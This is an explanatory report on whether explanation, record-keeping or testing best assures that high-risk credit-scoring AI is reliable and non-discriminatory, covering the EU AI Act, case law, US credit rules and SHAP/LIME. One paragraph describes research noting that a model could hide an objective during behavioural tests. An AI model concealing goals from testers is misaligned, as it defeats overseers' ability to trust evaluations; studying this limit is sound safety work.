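# Explanation or verification: how to assure that high-risk AI systems are reliable and non-discriminatory

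## What explanation, traceability and verification each claim to show

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those that serve as a safety component of a regulated product or that organisations use in a listed field such as hiring, credit or welfare. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must supply explanations and records. It must also control bias and make the system accurate and robust. A robust system behaves correctly when inputs contain disturbances or conditions change. Lawyers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about how these requirements relate. Some hold that nobody should rely on a system without seeing why it gives its answers. Others reply that measured performance matters most, and that doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. The dispute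 is about assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true.

### A credit-scoring system and its evidence

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that credit scoring is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a machine-learning model, and a regulator wants to know whether the model is reliable and whether it discriminates. The bank could send an explanation of one refusal, the system's log and development file, or test results for each group of applicants.

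The explanation might be that the model refused this applicant mainly because her credit history is short. If the model is complicated, a separate method has to work this out afterwards, for instance by giving each input a number for its contribution to the score. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. If it is accurate, it supports a claim about how the model treated her, and she can compare the recorded history with her own papers. It may still confuse her. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe notices from a credit agency that praise a customer for using little of her credit and also warn her that she has too few open accounts. Each notice may be a fair comment on part of the score, but the customer can't tell whether to borrow more or less because she can't see how the score weighs one part against the other.

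An interpretable model needs no second program to explain it, because it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. One example is a table that assigns points based on months of credit history. The opposite is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses that term both for functions too complicated for anyone to follow and for simple ones that a company keeps secret.

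The log and development file provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and what it did. They support claims about the past, such as which version of the model scored the application, on what inputs, and whether a loan officer confirmed the refusal. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly defines accountability as the degree to which someone can trace every decision to a specific model version. According to *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), the Act also requires the file to demonstrate that the system complies with the legal requirements. The file can do this only as well as the tests it records, so even a complete file is weak evidence of compliance if the model was badly tested.

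To produce the test results, the bank runs the model on past applications whose outcomes it knows and counts the mistakes separately for women and men, or for younger and older applicants. This is verification, which means checking by test or mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. The requirement might be that the refusal rates of women and men who would repay differ by no more than two percentage points. Validation means checking that a system does what people need in its real setting, and a model can pass verification but fail validation. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so good results for past borrowers don't show how the model treats the kind of applicant the bank used to turn away. Medical writers use "validation" more loosely, for any careful measurement of performance, whether on data held back from training or data from another hospital.

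### One decision and all decisions

An explanation of a refusal concerns the model's output for one application, or at most for that application and its near neighbours. Claims about reliability and discrimination range over many applications. Some of them are statistical. The two-point requirement above limits the quantity

D = P(refusal | woman who would repay) − P(refusal | man who would repay).

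Other claims are universal. An example is that, for every possible applicant, changing only the recorded sex leaves the decision unchanged. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but establishing it requires either testing every possible input or giving a proof.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans that all of them would repay. The model refuses 300 of the women and 200 of the men, each because of a short credit history. All 500 explanations are true, and none mentions sex or shows that the refusal rate is ten percentage points higher for women. Finding that difference requires counting the refusals in each group.

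Conversely, none of the 300 women can learn from the ten points whether the bank would have accepted a man with her record. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that success in predicting a population is not enough to justify a consequential judgement of one person, who may resemble others in the data on every recorded feature but differ in something nobody recorded. Its example is an employer who treats an accurate forecast that an applicant will soon leave the job as evidence of poor diligence, even though nobody has measured the applicant's diligence.

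Unlike a single explanation, a large set of explanations can suggest a hypothesis about the whole system, which the count then tests. If the explanations of all 500 refusals point to credit history, and women in the sample have shorter histories, an investigator has reason to examine whether the use of credit history disadvantages women. Much of the disagreement below depends on whether a writer is thinking of the person facing one decision or the auditor reviewing thousands.

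### The case for validation first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that, for decisions about an individual patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to earn the trust of staff, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as medicine had hoped. In their view, rigorous validation serves these aims more directly. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, and fall back on unwarranted intuition. Ghassemi did not reject explanations entirely; *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk on the subject, describes them as a means to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

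*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, July 2021) describes how post-hoc explanation usually works. A second algorithm is fitted to the predictions of the black box, which was itself fitted to the original data. The black box still makes the decisions, but the imitator supplies the reasons, which need not have any causal connection with what happened inside the black box. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a quite different explanation. After an accident, investigators would have to piece together partial accounts of several opaque components. If regulators approve only models that a simple imitator can approximate, accuracy may suffer where data are most complex, as in images and gene sequences.

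On this view, regulators should instead ask how well a device performs when its intended users use it, and at least some of the riskier devices should go through proper clinical trials. Few physicians know the design of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but they still have good reason to trust those drugs. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that users tend to interpret explanations as causal. A doctor may then believe a poor model because its reasons look familiar, or dismiss a good one because its reasons look unfamiliar.

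This may apply less to the bank than it seems. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a system that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. When allocating scarce goods, they would use an interpretable model from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. Deciding who gets a loan is more like allocating dialysis machines than reading a heart trace. Credit data also consist of a few dozen meaningful columns, and they concede that complex models may have little advantage on data of this kind.

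Experiments could support the case for validation first by showing that users given only a model's predictions decide as well as users given the same predictions with explanations. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, concluded from a mixed body of such work that explanations rarely help a human and an AI adviser do better together than either does alone. Evidence against validation first would be a model that passed demanding validation and then did harm through a fault that examining its reasons would have exposed. One well-known case offers some support to both sides. A neural network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which marks the type of machine. Rudin argues that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have made this impossible to miss. But Mukundan and colleagues point out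 that the network's performance also varied from hospital to hospital, so testing at other sites was enough to reveal a problem, though not its cause.

### Validation as the main legal duty

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the medical argument into a proposal for regulation in general. They use "validation" to mean ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, which covers both verification and validation as defined above. They classify systems along two axes and propose a different response for each combination.

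| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Example: linear regression for managing stock. The best case, though often confined to simpler models or lower stakes. | Example: an accurate deep-learning system. Acceptable, with liability rules and incentives for transparency. |
| **Not valid** | Example: a transparent model with little testing behind it. Unfit for high-stakes use; regulators can let developers refine it in a supervised trial with lighter duties. | Example: a credit scorer built on incomplete or biased data. Audits and stress tests before release, and in some cases prohibition. |

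The argument rests on the two mixed cells. People may wrongly trust a model that everyone can follow but that gives wrong answers. An opaque model that gives right answers at least does its job, and making it explainable may reduce its accuracy and take time and money. So a regulator that can insist on only one property should choose validity. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would have independent bodies test high-risk systems before and after release, on the condition that developers still invest in explanation where the burden is reasonable and the benefit to fairness or oversight is significant.

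The table's weakness is that it treats validity as a property that a system either has or lacks. Mukundan and colleagues break validity into separate questions: whether the output measures what its name suggests, whether the evidence supports the relationship that the institution asserts, and whether that support extends to the people and setting where the institution will use the system. A credit model can do well on the second question and badly on the third, and a recession can move it from the table's top row to the bottom even if its code stays the same. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change. Their argument is conceptual, but its practical claim, that validation is cheaper and easier to apply at scale than explanation, could be tested by comparing what each costs providers and how many harmful faults each catches. The claim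 would be weaker if validated systems often went wrong between tests.

### Explanation as a guard against loss of control

Cinà and colleagues reply to the medical critics point by point. They accept that explanations can be wrong, that users misread them, that nobody has an objective measure of a good one, and that explanation cannot replace rigorous evaluation. But they call the choice between the two a "false dichotomy". They argue that thorough testing should be the default for every system, and that whether a given use also needs explanation is a separate question. A tool that predicts complications may need it if doctors are to weigh the reasons for the risk, while software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may not.

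Cinà and colleagues argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent clinicians from losing control of a system after it has been tested. A trial covers only the patients who took part, at the time they took part, and trials are slow, costly and often unrepresentative. Meanwhile, a model can become less reliable when its inputs change, rely on correlations that no longer hold, or treat a subgroup worse. If clinicians merely carry out whatever a validated system recommends, nobody is in a position to notice these problems. Cinà and colleagues also answer Ghassemi and colleagues on individual cases. A highlighted patch of an image does not reveal what the model recognised there, but a highlighted glucose value in a patient's record has a plain meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it ought to matter. Credit data have a plain meaning too.

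The claim for explanation has become more modest. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in its first version (2022), but only "a useful tool" by 2025. The first version also stated as fact that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanations reveal them to be implausible. The later version states only that developers may discard models for this reason. The original statement was the most testable in the article, and records from development teams could still confirm it. The case for explainable AI could also gain support from cases in which an explanation led users to report a fault that routine accuracy monitoring had missed. Experiments in which people look at the explanation of a faulty output and accept the output anyway would count heavily against it, because explanations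 are no safeguard if people don't notice the faults.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, identify a different limit to testing. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to establish bounds on bias and robustness, but such tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model that never had one. This limit matters little for a small credit scorer but could matter for a language-model agent that screens job applicants. However, the remedy they propose is to give expert examiners access to the model's internal workings, which is very different from giving the applicant an explanation.

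### Verifiability: predictions that people can check

Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, suspect that no method will be able to explain the most capable systems, so they propose that a system predict several things the user already knows, along with the one nobody can yet check. For example, a neural network forms one internal representation of a brain scan and uses it to predict Alzheimer's disease as well as the patient's age and sex, which are not part of its input. The doctor compares the predicted age and sex with the patient's file. If they are wrong, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis.

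Patil and Heinrichs say openly that this is no watertight proof, since the system could be wrong about everything at once. They think this unlikely if the predictions are somewhat independent of each other. There is a difficulty here. The doctor needs to know how probable an error in the diagnosis is once the checks have come out right, and if errors in the checks were fully independent of errors in the diagnosis, the checks would carry no information about it. Suppose the diagnosis is wrong for 10% of patients. Suppose the network gets age and sex right for 95% of patients with a correct diagnosis and for only 50% of those with a wrong one. Among patients who pass the check, the share of wrong diagnoses falls to

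(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%.

If the network gets age and sex right for 95% of patients whatever the diagnosis, the share stays at 10%. The proposal therefore depends on a correlation that developers can measure on old cases, separately for each use. Patil and Heinrichs concede that nobody knows in general which checks to choose, that badly chosen ones would make the method "just a gimmick", and that extra tasks may reduce accuracy.

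In lending, a bank could have the model predict facts that the bank has on file but keeps out of the model's inputs, such as years at the present address. Sex would be an awkward choice, because a credit model that can infer an applicant's sex is able to treat women differently, although Patil and Heinrichs suggest predicting it as a protection against bias. Another of their ideas, a task on which the model should do no better than chance, fits better.

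*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes a related but stricter idea, in which systems deliver a certificate with each result so that someone else can verify that the result deserves trust. This requires a precise property that can be checked, and whether a customer will repay cannot be checked until the loan ends.

### Interpretable models in place of explanations

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that the debate about explaining black boxes skips an earlier question, whether to use them at all. A post-hoc explanation imitates the model and cannot match it everywhere, because then the original model would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones. Even an explanation that nearly always matches the model's predictions can be wrong about how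 the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made roughly this mistake when they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Even if they did, COMPAS could still produce worse results for Black defendants, and checking that requires data on outcomes as well as a list of the model's inputs.

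The objection that explanations are unfaithful to the model is strong against models built to imitate a black box, but weaker against more limited statements such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified." Such a statement can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access can check it by running the model. Rudin objects to these statements for other reasons, including that the smallest change that would alter the outcome differs from person to person.

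An interpretable model avoids the problem of faithfulness because its explanation is its computation. Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The model predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see from these rules how the model decides every case, including that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record. The model's simplicity makes this unequal treatment visible but does not remove it.

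Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful columns, though nearly everyone in the field assumes they are. Her reason is that finite data usually allow many different models with close to the best accuracy. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, but nothing guarantees this for a particular dataset.

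In credit scoring, a points-based model has performed about as well as a black-box one. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, built the model using about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit with 23 features. It cuts each feature at a few thresholds, assigns points, adds the points within ten themed groups and combines the groups. For example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points from that feature. On held-out data the model reached an AUC of 0.806, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. XGBoost, a strong black-box method, reached 0.800 on the same prepared features. Chen and colleagues also ruled out negative points where more of a risk factor must mean more risk. The model's form therefore guarantees, without any testing, that a longer credit history never raises any applicant's predicted risk,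 other things equal. It does not guarantee anything about the refusal rates for women and men, which the bank would still have to measure.

One dataset is weak evidence for a general rule, and later comparisons are mixed. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models of this family remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features acting in combination. The interpretable neural network presented in *XNNTab* (2025) matched the standard black-box models on two datasets and did slightly worse than XGBoost on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that systematic comparisons are still scarce. It tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those built to be sparse take much longer to train.

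Rudin proposes a law against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under the milder rule, the bank could compare the accuracy of the two kinds of model on its own loans instead of arguing about which is more accurate in general.

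## What the law requires for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act contains neither the ban that Rudin proposes nor the milder duty to compare a black box with interpretable models. Most of its duties for high-risk systems bind the provider, and a few bind the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the lending example the bank is the deployer, and it is also the provider if it builds its own scorer. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended several of these duties and postponed nearly all of them.

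### Duties to explain

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's purpose and the accuracy it reached in testing. They must also describe its ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". If a credit-scoring system has no such ability, its provider can arguably still comply by telling the bank what the scores mean, for instance that about 12% of applicants who score 580 default. The bank can then interpret a score without knowing why a particular applicant received it.

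Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The duty concerns what supervisors are able to do more than what they actually do, so a clear warning on the screen goes some way towards meeting it even if loan officers continue to approve whatever the scoring system recommends. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for police and border authorities.

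Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision, such as an applicant, the right to demand an explanation. The right covers most kinds of system in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and applies when a deployer relies on the system's output for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

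The text never explicitly requires an explainable model. The best argument that it does so indirectly starts from Article 86. If a credit score decided a loan application, a bank that can tell the applicant only that her score was too low has hardly explained the main elements of the decision. On that reading, lenders need some account of how the score was produced. But a post-hoc explanation would presumably be enough, and Article 86 has no test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model.

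### Duties to keep records

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that its provider and deployer can trace how it functioned, identify risks and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. For a credit-scoring system, the provider must decide which events are relevant. The log could plausibly omit an applicant's full inputs, and nobody could then rerun her case.

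The main document a deployer must produce is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services and, as the law firm Freshfields notes, deployers of credit scorers and of systems that price life and health insurance. Before first using the scorer, the bank must describe how it will use it and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, what harms they risk, how people will oversee it and what the bank will do if the harms occur. The bank must then notify the market surveillance authority.

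The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 is a forecast and a plan, so it is closer to record-keeping than to verification. The bank must consider the provider's information about risks, but Article 27 does not require it to run the scorer on its own applicants and count refusals. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that the duty is a minimum, so national authorities can demand stricter scrutiny before public bodies deploy a system, whereas the EU has fully harmonised the duties of providers. The Omnibus reduces the work for deployers by letting them reuse parts of the impact assessment they already write under data protection law.

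### Duties to test

The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to a general duty of verification. It requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, but the article sets no specific minimum. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and harmonised standards are supposed to provide the detail.

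Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find the wording of Article 15 hard to apply. The AI Act does not define robustness. In practice, it treats accidental disturbances as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to cover both. This could cause trouble because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, even though the two laws use the term differently.

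The required level of robustness is also unclear. One paragraph requires an "appropriate" level, and another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues interpret the second phrase as specifying the first, within the limits of the system's purpose and the state of the art. For attacks, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient", so they conclude that the duty is slightly stricter for errors and faults, which a provider can control better. "Consistent" performance might mean low variance over time, but some variance is unavoidable, and the Act doesn't define an acceptable amount. Providers must address "model flaws" where appropriate, but the term has no settled meaning in machine learning. Researchers also mostly test models, while the Act regulates whole systems, including databases, interfaces and backup plans.

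The most practical problem may be the choice of metric, which the Act leaves to the provider. Engineers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy when they disturb the inputs, so an accuracy metric that makes a system look better than it is can make it look more robust too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. On clean data, a credit-scoring system catches 60 of them and correctly passes 860 of the 900 who would repay, so it is 92% accurate. On disturbed data, it catches only 30 but correctly passes 880, so it is 91% accurate. The provider can truthfully report a loss of one percentage point, even though the system now catches half as many defaulters.

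Article 15 also has an explicit rule on feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data a system later learns from, but it applies only to systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that feedback loops can also affect fixed models, since their decisions may change the population they later score, and that the general duty of accuracy should cover these cases.

Article 10 also requires the data sets used for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Providers must examine them for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures" against any they find.

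### No limit on unequal outcomes

The hypothetical model refused 30% of women and 20% of men, all of whom would have repaid. This ten-point gap does not in itself breach any article of the AI Act. Article 10 covers biases in data sets, and a provider could examine the data carefully and still sell a model with this gap. Article 13 requires providers to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Nolte and colleagues find a firmer basis for requiring results by group in the annex on technical documentation, from which they conclude that providers should measure accuracy separately for the groups on whom they intend the system to be used. An authority that reads the documentation could then see the gap, but the annex does not limit how large it can be.

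Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) presents two legal scholars' study of how four EU laws use the word "fairness". The AI Act mentions fairness in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, but imposes no fairness requirement on systems or their operators. The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but the final text dropped it. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical content for the term to come from harmonised standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination.

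The limit therefore comes from equality law, which sets no numerical threshold either. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The bank would argue that a short credit history predicts default. The women would reply that they would have repaid, and that another measure might have shown this. A court needs the refusal rates to establish the disadvantage, and evidence about alternatives to decide whether the bank can justify it. An explanation that correctly identifies credit history as the reason for the refusals helps to identify the rule in dispute, but it doesn't show whether the rule puts women at a disadvantage or whether the bank can justify it.

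### Sensitive data for finding bias

Counting refusals by group requires knowing each applicant's group. Data protection law makes it fairly easy to use data on sex or age but restricts "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank that bought its credit-scoring system can now rely on the Act to compare refusal rates by ethnic origin among its own applicants.

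It may do so only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure the data, limit their reuse and record why it needed them. The new article allows deployers to use the data but does not require them to look for bias.

Two of the conditions can make assurance harder. The first forbids sending the data to other parties or giving them access to it. Read literally, this stops the bank from sending applicants' ethnic origin to the scorer's provider, which is the party able to retrain the model, and makes an outside auditor's work harder. The second requires the bank to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy, but an investigator who arrives two years later may find the result of a bias test and have no way to repeat it.

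A deployer can't measure discrimination by ethnic origin without a lawful way to learn or estimate people's ethnic origin. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real", which therefore seems too harsh for this change.

### Who checks

For nearly every use in Annex III, including hiring, credit and welfare, the provider assesses its own system. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of the list, which does not involve a notified body, the EU's name for an approved independent assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the documentation matches how it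 designed and developed the system. The procedure does not require anyone to run new tests on the system.

Providers of biometric systems, point 1 on the list, may assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own work even when there are no standards, and then has little more than the word "appropriate" to judge it against.

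Providers have discretion even earlier, when they classify their systems. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and therefore isn't high-risk, though it must document this and register the system. After interviewing providers, deployers and experts, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, or FRA (2025), warned that unclear classification could create loopholes. It also found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess the risks to fundamental rights systematically. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but the finding is a concern because the procedure depends on the provider's competence as well as its honesty.

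The case for self-assessment is that providers know their systems best and that there may be too few qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool in Europe. Article 43 lets the Commission bring in notified bodies later, after considering how well internal control works and whether those bodies have the capacity. Providers must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

Most outside checks happen after a system is released. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain the system's documentation, which under the Omnibus they request through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to show whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, Article 77 of the Act lets them ask that authority to organise technical testing of the system.

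### Dates and older systems

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

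Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank could use an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2027 indefinitely. It is unclear from the text whether routine retraining on new loans counts as a change in design, and the answer is likely to matter a good deal.

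It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. The postponement covers the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on what counts as a high-risk system, and the rules that define this do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is also broad enough to exempt them from Article 86. An applicant refused in 2028 by a scoring system from 2027 would therefore be safer relying on data protection law.

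### The Court of Justice on credit decisions

Data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

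The word "actually" makes this requirement more demanding than the text of Article 86. Reasons drawn from a simple model that imitates the scorer may fail this test. A true statement that one more year of credit history would have changed the result is less likely to fail. When a company claims that information is a trade secret, the Court required it to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer sees. This lets someone other than the company examine the explanation.

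The data protection right is also narrower because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had already interpreted this broadly in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by treating the score itself as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a loan officer weighs the score with other factors, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

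### Reasons and outcomes in US credit law

United States credit law has separate rules on discrimination and on explaining decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender that refuses an application must also send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

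The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method of finding the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose a scorer gives these points:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 25 |
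| Existing debt | 10 | 20 | 35 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost 20 points on credit history and 10 on debt, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 15 on credit history and 25 on debt, so debt is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and anyone could follow the model. With two factors, the notice would probably mention both, but with dozens, two lenders using the same scorer could send her quite different lists of reasons. The commentary also allows a notice to name a factor without describing how it counted against her.

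In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that the lenders cannot give specific and accurate reasons. This comes closer to requiring explainability than anything in the AI Act, though lenders may still use a black box if a post-hoc method can produce those reasons well enough.

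Outcomes fall under the doctrine of disparate impact. A neutral practice is unlawful under this doctrine if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the business either cannot justify it or could have used a less harmful alternative. Federal agencies long applied the doctrine to credit, and in employment they used a rough numerical screen, the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That July the regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact, and in November the Bureau proposed to amend Regulation B to state that the credit statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

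Legal protection against disparate impact now depends on the type of decision. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Neither a presidential order nor a change in Regulation B can repeal those protections, so private claims do not depend on whether agencies choose to enforce them. Protection is weaker for other consumer loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention discriminatory effects, and the doctrine has rested largely on Regulation B and on what Congress said when it passed the law. Without support in the regulation, a claimant has to persuade a court that the statute itself covers disparate impact. Lenders still have a statutory duty to give every refused applicant accurate reasons, even if no federal regulator compares their refusal rates by race.

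States can still pursue disparate-impact claims under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts 2.5 million dollars to settle allegations about its underwriting models. According to the state's attorney general, one model used the average loan default rate of an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The case settled, so no court ruled on whether the college default rate was a justified predictor.

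## Mathematical results on what feature attributions can reveal

A lender that needs reasons for a black-box model's decisions will usually use a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Mathematics can settle part of what one can conclude from these numbers, and researchers have worked out much of that part.

### How LIME and SHAP work

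Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model around one input. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a loan application and has the black box score each one. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, then fits a linear formula with only a few inputs to the scores. The weights in this formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

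L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates the black box f on the copies, π is the weighting by closeness and Ω penalises complexity. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the application, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind to find. LIME can at least report how poor the fit is.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took SHAP from game theory, where the Shapley value divides winnings among players who earned them jointly. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's average score when the inputs in the set S keep this applicant's values and the other inputs vary as they do among applicants in general. With d inputs, the attribution to input j is

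φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The second bracket is the change in the average score from fixing input j as well. The fraction averages this change over every order in which one could fix the inputs. The attributions always add up to the output minus the average:

φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − average score.

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants with both a high income and low debt, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have low debt, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant with both, fixing income first raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, and fixing it after debt raises the average from 0.5 to 1. The attribution to income is the mean of these two increases, (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. Debt gets the same, and the two attributions add up to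 0.75, the amount by which this applicant's score exceeds the average.

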